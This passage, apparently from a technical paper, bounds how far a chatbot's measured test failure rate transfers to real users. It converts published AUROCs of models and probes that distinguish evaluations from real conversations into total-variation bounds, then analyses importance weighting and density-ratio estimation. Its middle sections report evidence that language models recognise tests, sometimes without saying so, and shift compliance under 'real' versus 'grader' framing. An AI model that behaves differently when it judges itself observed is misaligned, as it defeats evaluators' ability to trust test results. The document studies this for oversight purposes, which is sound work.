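To convert it, pick any threshold and flag every conversation that scores above it. Let $u$ be the share of real conversations that the detector flags. The share of tests that it flags can exceed $u$ by at most the TV, because "the score is above the threshold" is an event like any other. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, follow earlier work by Sadasivan and co-authors in integrating this limit over all values of $u$:

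$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(u+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,du = \tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

The right-hand side equals $1-\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})^2$, and solving for TV gives

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}.$$

The derivation uses only the detector's own thresholds, so the same limit applies to the largest difference over any class of functions that contains the detector, even if that class is much smaller than the class of all functions.

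### How well models tell tests from real conversations

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from benchmarks and 333 that they class as real use. The second group includes coding sessions that programmers published and chats from public links and datasets. Twelve language models served as detectors, each reading a transcript followed by a two-choice question, such as whether the interaction came from a test suite or a production setting. A transcript's score was the share of questions that the model answered with "evaluation".

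The wording of the questions matters. Li and colleagues assembled 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best combination of up to five for each model. A fixed set that suits one model can lower another's AUROC by as much as 0.08.

AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. All 12 models date from March 2026 or earlier, so current models can probably do better.

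Several features of the design could distort these figures. For example, asking a model whether a conversation is a test may itself raise suspicion, which is a serious problem for measuring whether models notice tests unprompted. It does not affect the conversion to TV, because the score still depends only on the transcript, and any such score gives a valid lower bound on TV.

A bigger difficulty is that the real transcripts in the benchmark came from many different models, each with its own style, whereas an operator runs the same chatbot in the test and in public. In a separate experiment with six models, the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores. Every detector rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. When Li and colleagues kept only the users' first messages and had each detector write its own reply, the ranking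 reversed, and the conversations that users had started with Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests.

On balance, this mixture seems to have made tests harder to detect, since a statistical correction for it raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. The corrected figures can't be used in the inequality, because the correction adjusts only the scores of real transcripts. A detector would need to know which transcripts are real to apply it, but its task is to determine that.

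Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their public collection is unlikely to match any company's actual traffic. Some of its "real" conversations are red-teaming dialogues, which may be hard to distinguish from tests because people in them deliberately try to provoke bad behavior.

An earlier benchmark by Needham and co-authors (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the best AUROC among nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, where a model uses tools over many steps.

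Smaller open models do worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) tested 37 of them, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 chat transcripts of the same type. Twenty-four of the models beat chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, compared with about 0.07 for making a model ten times larger.

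Other researchers look inside the network with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its answer). In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of short phrases. One phrase in each pair mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The researchers then tested the probes on real chats and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the probes separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model, though at some layers they did worse than chance.

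### Format is part of the difference

Probes may detect a prompt's format more than a concept of being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to separate standard benchmark questions from the opening messages of real chats. She then had another model rewrite real users' messages as benchmark questions, for example in multiple-choice form. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts.

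Nayan and colleagues ran their open models on the same collection, where the format no longer reveals the answer. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and one model's fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508.

Format is a confound in studies of whether models understand that they are being tested, but for a transfer bound it is a real difference between S and T. If the test consists of multiple-choice questions and users write in free form, a rich class contains functions that fail only on free-form text, whether or not the network has any concept of a test. The figure measured without controlling for format is therefore the relevant one for an operator whose test prompts look like benchmark questions.

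Devbunova also trained probes on all four combinations of purpose and format, holding back a fifth of the prompts for testing. One probe classified 98.5% of ordinary benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary chat messages. The TV between those two collections is therefore about 0.985 or more, and a chatbot with a measured failure rate of 0.1% would have a bound of at least 98.6%.

### What happens to the chatbot's bound

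None of these papers converts its AUROCs into distances. The last two columns below convert them using the inequality derived above, then add the chatbot's measured failure rate of 0.1%.

| Detector and transcripts | AUROC | TV is at least | Bound on users' failure rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, strongest model | 0.89 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Li and colleagues, weakest models | 0.76 | 0.31 | 31% |
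| Needham and co-authors, best overall | 0.83 | 0.42 | 42% |
| Needham and co-authors, best on agentic transcripts | 0.95 | 0.68 | 68% |
| Nayan and colleagues, best open model | 0.714 | 0.24 | 24% |
| Nayan and colleagues, format controlled | 0.622 | 0.13 | 13% |
| Heidari and colleagues, probes at the best layer | above 0.70 | 0.23 | 23% |

The first row shows that even someone who knew the true TV could not use it to promise fewer than 53 failures in 100 conversations. The 53% is not itself a guarantee, because the true TV could be larger than the value used in the calculation. A weaker detector does not lower the bound that a stronger one has established on the same transcripts, because the divergence depends on the best detector in the class.

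If Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the transcripts as well as any classifier could, the total variation distance would also be at most $2 \times 0.89 - 1 = 0.78$, but nobody can show that it does.

These figures apply only to the transcripts in each study. An operator whose test prompts closely resemble users' prompts would have a smaller TV, and one who tests with exam questions would have a larger one. If we treat the 746 transcripts as independent draws, the sampling error in AUROC is about 0.02 either way, which could lower the 0.53 to about 0.49.

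Longer contexts make matters worse. In the example with three kinds of prompt, the TV between a single test prompt and a single user's prompt was 0.20. Suppose now that the context is a session of 50 prompts, each an independent draw from the same percentages. The overlap between the two distributions, which is $1-\mathrm{TV}$, is at most

$$\Big(\sum_x \sqrt{S(x)\,T(x)}\Big)^{50} \approx 0.963^{50} \approx 0.15,$$

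because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product. The TV between sessions is thus at least 0.85, although nobody has changed the mix of prompts. Real sessions stay on a topic, so their prompts are not independent and the distance usually grows more slowly. Still, adding text to a context can never make the best possible classifier worse, as Schnell notes.

### Noticing a test and behaving differently

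As with the even and odd numbers, a large distance does not show that the chatbot behaves worse with users. For example, if its system prompt contains the date, the date alone perfectly distinguishes test inputs from users' inputs, even if it has no effect on the chatbot's failures.

An experiment by Nayan and colleagues shows that the divergence can be large even when models' behavior barely changes. They took 200 harmful requests and added a line telling the model either that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the answer. A classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by reading the added line, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Yet 35 open models complied with an average of 12.2% of the requests with the first line and 13.2% with the second.

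Compliance can shift much more in individual models than it does on average. Compared with the plain requests, a line presenting the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, while the "real" and "grader" lines lowered compliance by as much as 44 points in a single model. Most effects were smaller, and only 21 of 140 comparisons were statistically significant. In the same study, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test awareness was significant, so a model's skill at recognizing tests is a poor substitute for measuring how it behaves when it recognizes one.

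The true gap may well be tiny for a particular chatbot, but a rich function class also contains functions for which the gap is large, and the test results cannot rule them out.

Devbunova's probe, for example, misclassified 1.5% of benchmark questions as real use and classified every chat message correctly. A chatbot that failed one time in 15 when the probe classified its input as real use, and never otherwise, would fail on 0.1% of benchmark questions, as in the running example, but on 6.7% of chat messages. The operator's record rules out a chatbot that failed every time the probe classified its input as real use, because it would fail on 1.5% of benchmark questions. When the detector is imperfect, a low measured failure rate therefore limits how often the chatbot can fail in real use, but a bound that adds the TV to the source error doesn't account for this.

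In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues knew that one could construct a function that matches a simple rule on the source domain but not on the target. They believed such cases do not occur in realistic problems when the hypothesis class is rich enough, because the correct labels are about equally simple in both domains. That belief was reasonable for their part-of-speech tagger, since nouns are much the same in newspapers and biomedical abstracts. It is harder to defend for the failures of a model that can recognize a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its safety-related behavior.

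### What could justify a smaller class

Localized divergences leave out functions that fit the source data poorly. The version in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) keeps only hypotheses with low source error. This can tighten a bound considerably for an ordinary classifier. But a chatbot that fails only when a conversation looks real also has low source error, so localization doesn't exclude it.

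An operator can shrink the class by limiting what the model receives. If software removes the date and replaces every system prompt with the same text before the model reads the input, the model's failures cannot depend on the date or the original system prompt. The operator can then measure the distance on the remaining input, and it will be no larger than before. But the users' own words have to stay, and they may differ from the test prompts in topic, language and style.

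Operators can use paired tests to study cues they cannot remove. They change one feature of a prompt, such as its format, and check whether the failure rate changes. As a control, Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts twice to measure how much the results varied when nothing changed. If no verdict changed in 3,000 independent pairs, the chance that the cue changes a verdict would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that cue and to prompts like those in the pairs. If the prompts come from the test set, the result gives no evidence about a cue that matters only in combination with something found in users' conversations.

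Evidence from inside the model could in principle cover cues that nobody has thought of. If researchers could find everything in the network that distinguishes tests from real use, remove it and see no change in failures, they would have a reason to exclude functions that depend on the distinction. Current probes fall well short of finding everything. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between their probes' scores and what the models wrote about being tested, with correlations below 0.19. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts so that models' answers about being tested fell below chance, probes still distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. A model that gives no sign of recognizing a test may therefore still contain the information.

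*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes for a different task, predicting whether a model built to study unspoken awareness would produce a particular marker. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and several others were close to chance. These scores cannot be converted into a distance between test and use, because the probes predicted the marker rather than the origin of the prompt. They do show that a probe's failure to detect a property is weak evidence that the property is absent.

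## Importance weighting when support is missing or thin

A divergence bound grows with the whole difference between test prompts and users' prompts, including differences unrelated to failures. Importance weighting instead weights each failure by how common its prompt is among users relative to the test set. It needs no function class or joint error, but it does need the density ratio of every prompt that produced a failure. Estimating these ratios from text is a separate problem. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (Shalizi, 2012), a commentary on the standard bounds, attributes exact ratios to "the Good Fairy of Covariate Shift Adaptation". Even with exact ratios, the method can need more test data than anyone could collect.

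### The reweighting identity

Write $w(x) = T(x)/S(x)$ for the density ratio. If every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, then

$$R_T = \sum_x T(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x S(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_S[w\,\ell].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $S(x)$, so it is invalid where $S(x)$ is zero. With $n$ test prompts, the operator replaces the expectation with the average $\hat R_w = \frac1n \sum_i w(x_i) L_i$, where $L_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this average is the target risk.

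Full overlap is slightly more than the identity requires. The source only has to cover the target inputs on which a failure can happen, as Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, point out. If scanned documents never made the chatbot fail, their absence from the test would do no harm. But an operator whose test contains no scanned documents has no way of knowing that. In general,

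$$R_T = \mathbb{E}_S[w\,\ell] + \sum_{x:\,S(x)=0} T(x)\,\ell(x),$$

and the test provides no information about the last sum.

### The largest weight and the average squared weight

The weighted average is right in expectation, but it can be far off in any one test. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, bound the error. If no weight exceeds $M$, every weighted loss lies between 0 and $M$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

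$$|R_T - \hat R_w| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the chatbot example with three kinds of prompt, the largest weight is 10. With 95% confidence, the weighted estimate from 10,000 test prompts is off by at most 13.6 percentage points.

Bernstein's inequality does better because it uses the variance of the weighted losses as well as their range:

$$R_T \le \hat R_w + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

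The term containing the largest weight now shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and the slower term depends on the average squared weight. For the chatbot, that average is $0.8 \times 0.75^2 + 0.19 \times 1.58^2 + 0.01 \times 10^2 \approx 1.92$. The two terms add 3.6 percentage points to the weighted estimate of 1%, giving an upper limit of 4.6%. The bound based on total variation distance (TV) was 20.1%, so knowing the ratios helps a great deal here.

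The average squared weight equals $1+\chi^2$, where

$$\chi^2(T\|S) = \sum_x \frac{(T(x)-S(x))^2}{S(x)}$$

is the chi-squared divergence, 0.92 for the chatbot. It leads to a common rule of thumb. The square of an unweighted loss averages at most 1, and the square of a weighted loss averages at most $1+\chi^2$. So $n$ weighted prompts allow about the same guarantee as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\chi^2}$$

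unweighted ones. This is the effective sample size, and for the chatbot it is about 5,200.

That effective sample size overstates the precision of this test, because it depends only on the weights, and all the failures are in role-play, where the weight is highest. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 0.32 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts drawn from real users it would be 0.10 points, and about 1,000 such prompts would match the weighted test's precision. When failures are rare, the operator can need up to $M$ times as many test prompts as user prompts for the same precision.

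The error itself can grow with $\chi^2$, not just the upper bound. Cortes and colleagues show that if the weights vary enough and the class contains a hypothesis that always errs, then with probability above a fixed positive constant, some hypothesis has a weighted estimate that is off by at least $\sqrt{\chi^2/4n}$.

Importance weights may have no maximum. Shalizi takes two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 0.05, almost indistinguishable on a graph. The ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tail, so the first two bounds are infinite. Yet the average squared weight is only 1.0025, so reweighting reduces the effective sample size by only a quarter of one percent. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that requires only a finite average squared weight. Ignoring logarithms, it shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$ rather than $n^{-1/2}$, so making it ten times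 smaller takes about 460 times as much data instead of 100 times.

How well importance weighting works depends heavily on which of the two distributions is wider. For normal distributions, the average squared weight is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, a learner using weighted examples did well when the source was 0.75 times as wide as the target. At 0.3 times, its error rate was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. A set of tidy, well-spelled test prompts probably has a narrower distribution than the prompts in real use.

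### Three levels of weak support

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys density ratios for sequences in fields from chemistry to language-model training and distinguishes three levels of trouble.

Support is missing when the target contains inputs that the source cannot produce. A benchmark has this problem if we treat it as a fixed list, because it gives zero probability to every prompt not on the list. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 user messages matches one of them word for word. Reweighting then covers 0.01% of use, and the failure rate on the other 99.99% could be anything.

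One can instead treat the list of prompts as a sample from a wider distribution, such as everything its writers might have written. This may restore overlap, but nobody can calculate the probability that those writers would have produced a given prompt, so the importance ratios are unknown.

At the second level, the source can produce everything in the target but produces some of it very rarely. This happens when a language model writes the test prompts. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. An exponential is never zero, so every string up to the length limit has some probability and overlap formally holds. But suppose a user's prompt is 50 tokens long and the model gives each token a tenth of the probability it has among users. The density ratio of that prompt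 is $10^{50}$. (Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which sets their probabilities to zero and returns the problem to the first level.)

A prompt with such a weight will never appear in the test. The weights average 1 in expectation only because of prompts like this, and the prompts that do appear mostly have weights close to zero. The chatbot's weighted failure and success rates therefore both come out near zero. Cortes and colleagues observe of a similar case that the estimated probabilities of any event and its opposite are both negligible.

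At the third level, the two distributions have no inputs in common, although each part of an input may be common in both. Suppose each conversation has two messages. In the test, both are in English or both are in French, with equal probability. Users always write one message in each language, and either order is equally likely. Any single message is then equally likely to be English or French in both settings, but no complete conversation can occur in both, so the density ratio is zero on every test conversation.

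When a move at a single step is possible in the target but not in the source, sequences that avoid that move can still occur in both. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that one such gap is enough to separate whole sequences completely. But the share of target sequences that the source covers shrinks quickly with length. If each message has an independent 2% chance of including a scan, only 36% of 50-message sessions contain none, and the test covers none of the other 64%.

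The survey warns against treating missing support as merely high variance. More data or smaller weights can make an estimate look stable, but it still gives no information about the uncovered inputs. The data can only give a range of possible values, which further assumptions can narrow, such as that similar inputs have similar failure rates. Treating thin support as missing wastes information. An operator who set aside the 100 role-play prompts as too few would have to allow for any failure rate on 10% of use, even though those prompts are enough to show that the rate there is roughly 10%.

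### How thin overlap compounds

Suppose a language has two words, which are equally likely in the test but have probabilities of 55% and 45% among users. If all tokens are independent, $\chi^2$ for a single token is $0.05^2/0.5 + 0.05^2/0.5 = 0.01$, so reweighting single tokens reduces the effective sample size by about 1%.

The weight of a whole sequence is the product of its tokens' weights. For independent tokens, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so for a sequence of $k$ tokens

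$$1+\chi^2_k = (1+\chi^2_1)^k.$$

At 1,000 tokens this is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, so 10,000 test sequences have an effective sample size of less than one target sequence.

| Tokens per sequence | $1+\chi^2$ | Effective size of 10,000 samples | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3,700 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.48 | 150 |
| 10,000 | $1.6 \times 10^{43}$ | $6 \times 10^{-40}$ | $6 \times 10^{21}$ |

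Real tokens are not independent, so the formula does not apply to them as it stands. Part of it survives. Let $w_k$ be the density ratio of the first $k$ tokens, and $r_k$ the ratio of the two probabilities of token $k$ given the tokens before it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w_{k-1}^2\;\mathbb{E}_S[r_k^2 \mid \text{earlier tokens}]\big].$$

The inner expectation is 1 plus the $\chi^2$ of the next token given the text so far. It is never below 1, so a longer text never has a smaller $\chi^2$. If it is at least 1.01 after every possible beginning, the total is at least $1.01^k$, whether or not the tokens are independent. Chen and colleagues add that for sequences in which the influence of earlier terms gradually fades, the growth is still exponential, at a rate that depends on the process.

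The growth stops if the two distributions differ only at the start. In the chatbot example they differ only in the mix of topics, so the average squared weight is 1.92 whether the prompts have 10 tokens or 10,000. Real text probably lies between these cases. Once a few sentences have established the topic and style, much of what follows may be about equally likely under both distributions. But a language model that imitates users imperfectly can be slightly off at every token.

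Researchers who train language models on old logs see the same growth in their weights. According to Chen and colleagues, they often compute weights for single tokens or turns instead of whole responses. This keeps the weights manageable but can change the quantity being estimated. If a chatbot's failure depends on the whole conversation, the operator needs the weight for the whole conversation.

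### How many samples are enough

The third column of the table is too pessimistic. Extremely rare sequences with enormous weights dominate $\chi^2$, and an estimate can be fairly accurate without them. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{L}$, where $L = \mathrm{KL}(T\|S)$ is the average log weight of an input drawn from the target. A sample of $e^{L+t}$ is enough and a sample of $e^{L-t}$ is too small, if $t$ is large compared with the typical fluctuation of the log weight. The worst case for a small sample is a loss that equals 1 everywhere, as with a chatbot that always fails. The weighted estimate of its failure rate is then the average weight, which is usually well below the correct 100%.

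For 1,000 tokens of the two-word language, $L$ is 5.0 nats, so the threshold is about 150 samples instead of 21,000. This threshold is only approximate, because the log weight has a standard deviation of 3.2, a factor of more than 20 in either direction. In 10,000 test sequences, the word that users prefer will probably never appear more than about 560 times in one sequence, but it does in roughly a quarter of users' sequences. The test is therefore equivalent to far more than half a sample, but it still misses roughly a quarter of the target distribution.

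The growth is still exponential with KL instead of $\chi^2$, because KL adds up over tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the two-word language would need about $6 \times 10^{21}$ samples.

The usual check for whether the sample is too small is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from that same sample, but this check fails. Chatterjee and Diaconis show why, using 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads half the time in the source and 70% of the time in the target. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 samples. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small throughout, even at sample sizes where the weighted average is badly wrong, because the sample contains none of the heavily weighted sequences that would raise it.

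They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and accepting the estimate only if that average is small, say below 1%. They also give a case where this check fails. Let the source be uniform on $N$ inputs, and let the target put slightly more than half its probability on one of them and spread the rest evenly. Until the check draws that one input, every observed weight is ½, so no weight dominates and the effective sample size computed from those weights equals the full sample size. The only visible sign of the problem is that the weights average ½ when they should average 1.

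### Rare failures

These sample sizes are for estimates with a small absolute error. An operator estimating a failure rate near 0.1% needs a small relative error, because an estimate of 0% would be useless even though it is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Here Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target distribution with the target distribution restricted to failures, and the required sample size becomes the exponential of the KL divergence from the source to that narrower distribution.

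Beh and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let $p$ be the failure rate among users and $n$ the number of test prompts. The relative error goes to zero as $n$ grows if and only if the weight of a typical failing user input becomes negligible compared with $np$, the expected number of failures in $n$ user prompts. In the chatbot example the weight is 10 and $np$ is 100, which is just about workable, since the standard error is roughly a third of the estimate. With 1,000 test prompts, the weight and $np$ would both be 10, and the test would contain about one failure.

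If the test contains no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero whatever the weights are, because it is a weighted sum of zeros. Suppose the chatbot fails on 1% of users' prompts, but those prompts are a thousand times rarer in the test. A test of 10,000 prompts then has a 90% chance of containing no failures, in which case the weighted estimate is 0%.

The same condition shows when a test can give a more precise estimate than real traffic. If half the test prompts were role-play, the weight of a failing prompt would be 0.2, and 10,000 test prompts would give a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for 10,000 users' prompts. Engineers normally use importance sampling this way. They choose a source that produces the rare event often, and they know the exact probabilities under both the source and the target. A red team that concentrates on likely failures also chooses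 such a source, but it rarely knows how common its prompts are among users, and the gain disappears if the failures are mostly in prompts it seldom tests.

### What strict overlap would require

Many statistical guarantees avoid these difficulties by assuming that the weights are bounded. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) works out how strong this assumption is when each input has many parts. The paper is about causal inference, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Recording more about each person makes the comparison fairer but also makes it easier to predict who was treated. The operator faced the same trade-off in deciding how much of the context to record.

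In the operator's terms, mix equal numbers of test prompts and users' prompts, and consider the probability that a given prompt came from a user. Strict overlap requires this probability to stay between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for every prompt. With $\eta = 0.1$, all density ratios lie between 1/9 and 9. D'Amour and colleagues show that the KL divergence is then at most

$$(1-2\eta)\,\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} \approx 1.76 \text{ nats},$$

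and $\chi^2$ is at most 7.1, no matter how long the prompts are. Spread over a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 1.76 nats allows an average difference of only 0.0018 nats per token, and over a context of 100,000 tokens only a hundredth of that. The two-word language, at 0.005 nats per token, breaks the limit after about 350 tokens. Bounded weights therefore force long texts from the two distributions to be nearly identical, token by token, given what came before.

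The assumption also limits how accurately any classifier can tell test prompts from users' prompts. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 90%. Devbunova's probe averaged about 99% accuracy at telling benchmark questions from chat messages, so for those two collections $\eta$ can be at most about 0.0075, which allows ratios of more than 130.

To estimate target risk, the operator needs only one of the two bounds in strict overlap, the upper bound on the ratio of a text's probability among users to its probability in the test. No text can be much more common among users than in the test, but the test can contain any amount of material that users never send. The limit on length is just as tight under this weaker condition, because if no ratio exceeds 9, the average log ratio for the whole text cannot exceed $\log 9$, or 2.2 nats.

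A common response to poor overlap is trimming, or dropping the inputs whose origin is too easy to predict. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share left after trimming is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by $\eta$. For the two collections that Devbunova's probe separated, keeping only prompts with a 10% to 90% probability of coming from a given collection ($\eta = 0.1$) would leave at most 7.5% of them. Trimming would also change the question, since the result would describe only users whose prompts could be mistaken for test questions.

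The operator can get around the limit in two ways, both of which assume some simple structure. If the two distributions differ only through a summary of the text, such as its topic, then overlap in the summary guarantees overlap in the whole text. The chatbot example has this structure. If instead the failure rate depends only on a summary, the operator needs overlap only in that summary, however different the texts are otherwise. Unlabeled prompts can provide evidence against the first assumption, because if it holds, a classifier should be unable to tell test prompts from prompts in use on the same topic. The second assumption concerns how the chatbot behaves on prompts outside the test, so test results cannot confirm it.

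### Clipping, flattening and normalizing

Practitioners usually tame large weights by altering them. Clipping replaces $w$ with $u = \min(w, \theta)$ for some cap $\theta$. This lowers the variance but biases the estimate downward, and a valid upper bound has to add the bias back:

$$R_T \le \mathbb{E}_S[u\,\ell] + \big(1 - \mathbb{E}_S[u]\big).$$

The product $S(x)u(x)$ never exceeds $T(x)$, so the clipped average leaves out some of the target's probability. The second term adds all of the omitted probability, as if the chatbot always failed on it. This includes the probability of inputs that the test could never contain, so the inequality holds even when support is missing.

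With a cap of 1, the amount left out is exactly the TV. The inequality then gives the chatbot a bound of 0.1% + 20% = 20.1%, the same as before. So for the chatbot, the simplest transfer bound is equivalent to importance weighting with weights capped at 1. A higher cap uses more of what the operator knows about the ratios.

Clipping does not always improve a guarantee. With a cap of 5, the chatbot's estimate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the sampling allowance falls from 3.6 to 2.8 points, but the bias term adds 5 points, so the upper limit rises from 4.6% to 8.3%. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then the results got worse. Grouping weights of similar size and averaging within each group worked better.

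When overlap is very thin, clipping is necessary, but the bound is still too loose to be useful. Suppose the chatbot fails on none of 10,000 test sequences of 1,000 tokens from the two-word language. With a cap of 200, clipping leaves out 35% of the target and the sampling allowance is 20 points, so the bound is 55%. A cap of 30 gives 64% and a cap of 1,000 gives 73%. These are all better than the TV bound of 89%, but still too high to justify releasing the chatbot.

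Another method flattens the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) combines predictions made with several such powers and finds that this predicts well in the target compared with choosing a single power. Accepting some bias for more stability can be worthwhile in training, but when measuring a failure rate, that bias can make the estimate too low. For example, taking the square root of the chatbot's weights gives an estimated failure rate of 0.32%, a third of the true rate, because the weights that shrink most belong to the prompts that fail.

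Self-normalization divides the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, and the operator needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor. The estimate is slightly biased, and a guarantee must allow for the gap between the average weight and 1. Cortes and colleagues prove that this gap is small with high probability when the sample is large relative to the average squared weight. When the sample is too small, a few weights can dominate the sum, and the estimate may depend on whether the chatbot failed on one or two prompts.

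Chatterjee and Diaconis show that self-normalization needs about as many samples as ordinary weighting, and they construct a loss for which a smaller sample gives a completely wrong answer. In the two-word language, this loss describes a chatbot that fails whenever a sequence of 10,000 tokens contains more than about 5,400 copies of the word that users prefer. The chatbot fails for 98% of users. In a test of 10,000 sequences it almost certainly never fails, because the word appears about 5,000 times in each, give or take 50. Ordinary weighting gives a failure rate of 0 and a success rate close to 0, so an operator who checks whether the two add up to 100% can tell that something is wrong. Self-normalization makes them add up to 100%, so it gives a success rate of 100%.

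## Estimating the density ratio from text

To reweight the chatbot's test results, an operator needs the density ratio of every test prompt, which in practice has to be estimated, usually by training a classifier. Training requires a sample of users' prompts, perhaps from a trial release, but nobody has to judge the chatbot's answers to them. However, an operator with such a sample could also run the chatbot on those prompts and judge the answers directly. Estimating the ratios is therefore useful mainly when judging is expensive, for example when a doctor has to check every answer.

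### From a classifier to a ratio

Mix $n_S$ test prompts with $n_T$ users' prompts and train a classifier to estimate $p(x)$, the probability that a prompt $x$ in the mixture came from a user. On average, $x$ appears $n_T T(x)$ times among the users' prompts and $n_S S(x)$ times among the test prompts. The odds that it came from a user are the ratio of these two numbers, so

$$w(x) = \frac{T(x)}{S(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\cdot\frac{n_S}{n_T}.$$

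A mixture of 10,000 test prompts and 10,000 user prompts for the chatbot contains 100 role-play prompts from the test and 1,000 from users. A good classifier therefore gives a role-play prompt a probability of 0.909 of coming from a user. This corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, which is the correct density ratio.

The formula requires accurate probabilities, not just correct classifications. If two classifiers give a prompt a 99% and a 99.9% probability of coming from the users' sample, they make the same decision, but their ratios are 99 and 999. Telling these ratios apart requires data from the test sample, where such prompts are rare. Suppose one kind of prompt appears 100 times in the users' sample and should appear once, on average, in the test sample. The test sample will contain none of them 37% of the time, and the best-fitting ratio is then infinite. The ratio is 100 if the test sample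 contains one and 50 if it contains two.

The method fails when the classifier separates the two samples perfectly. In logistic regression, the training loss then keeps falling as the coefficients grow, without ever reaching a minimum. The estimated ratio approaches zero on every test prompt and infinity on every user prompt, so the weighted failure rate approaches zero however often the chatbot failed. Engineers prevent this by ending the training early, penalizing large coefficients or clipping the ratios, but the weights then depend mostly on those choices.

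### The density chasm

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly and still give a poor estimate of their density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this problem the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, estimates were usually good when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats and often severely wrong above that.

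They isolated the cause with two normal distributions centered on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The classifier had a single parameter and could represent the correct ratio exactly. They found the lowest loss by trying a grid of values, so neither a poor model nor a failed optimization could explain an error. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far off.

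A draw from the wide distribution has about a 2.4 in a million chance of landing within three standard deviations of the narrow one's center, so 10,000 draws will probably include none that do. Very different density ratios then separate the two samples almost equally well. The KL divergence from the wide distribution to the narrow one is only 13.3 nats, so 20 nats is not a safe limit for every problem.

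When Rhodes and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. Other common loss functions had the same problem.

The KL divergence between two distributions of text can reach 20 nats quickly because it adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, it takes 200 tokens, about a long paragraph. That per-token difference is small. Perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text, would be only 10.5% higher on users' prompts for a model that had learned the test prompts perfectly than for one that had learned the users' prompts perfectly.

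A shift only in the mix of topics, as in the chatbot example, never gets that far, however long the prompts are.

Even if the operator knew the exact density ratios, importance weighting would still need too many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule puts the requirement at roughly $e^{20}$ samples, or 485 million test prompts, for a KL divergence of 20 nats.

### Crossing the chasm in steps

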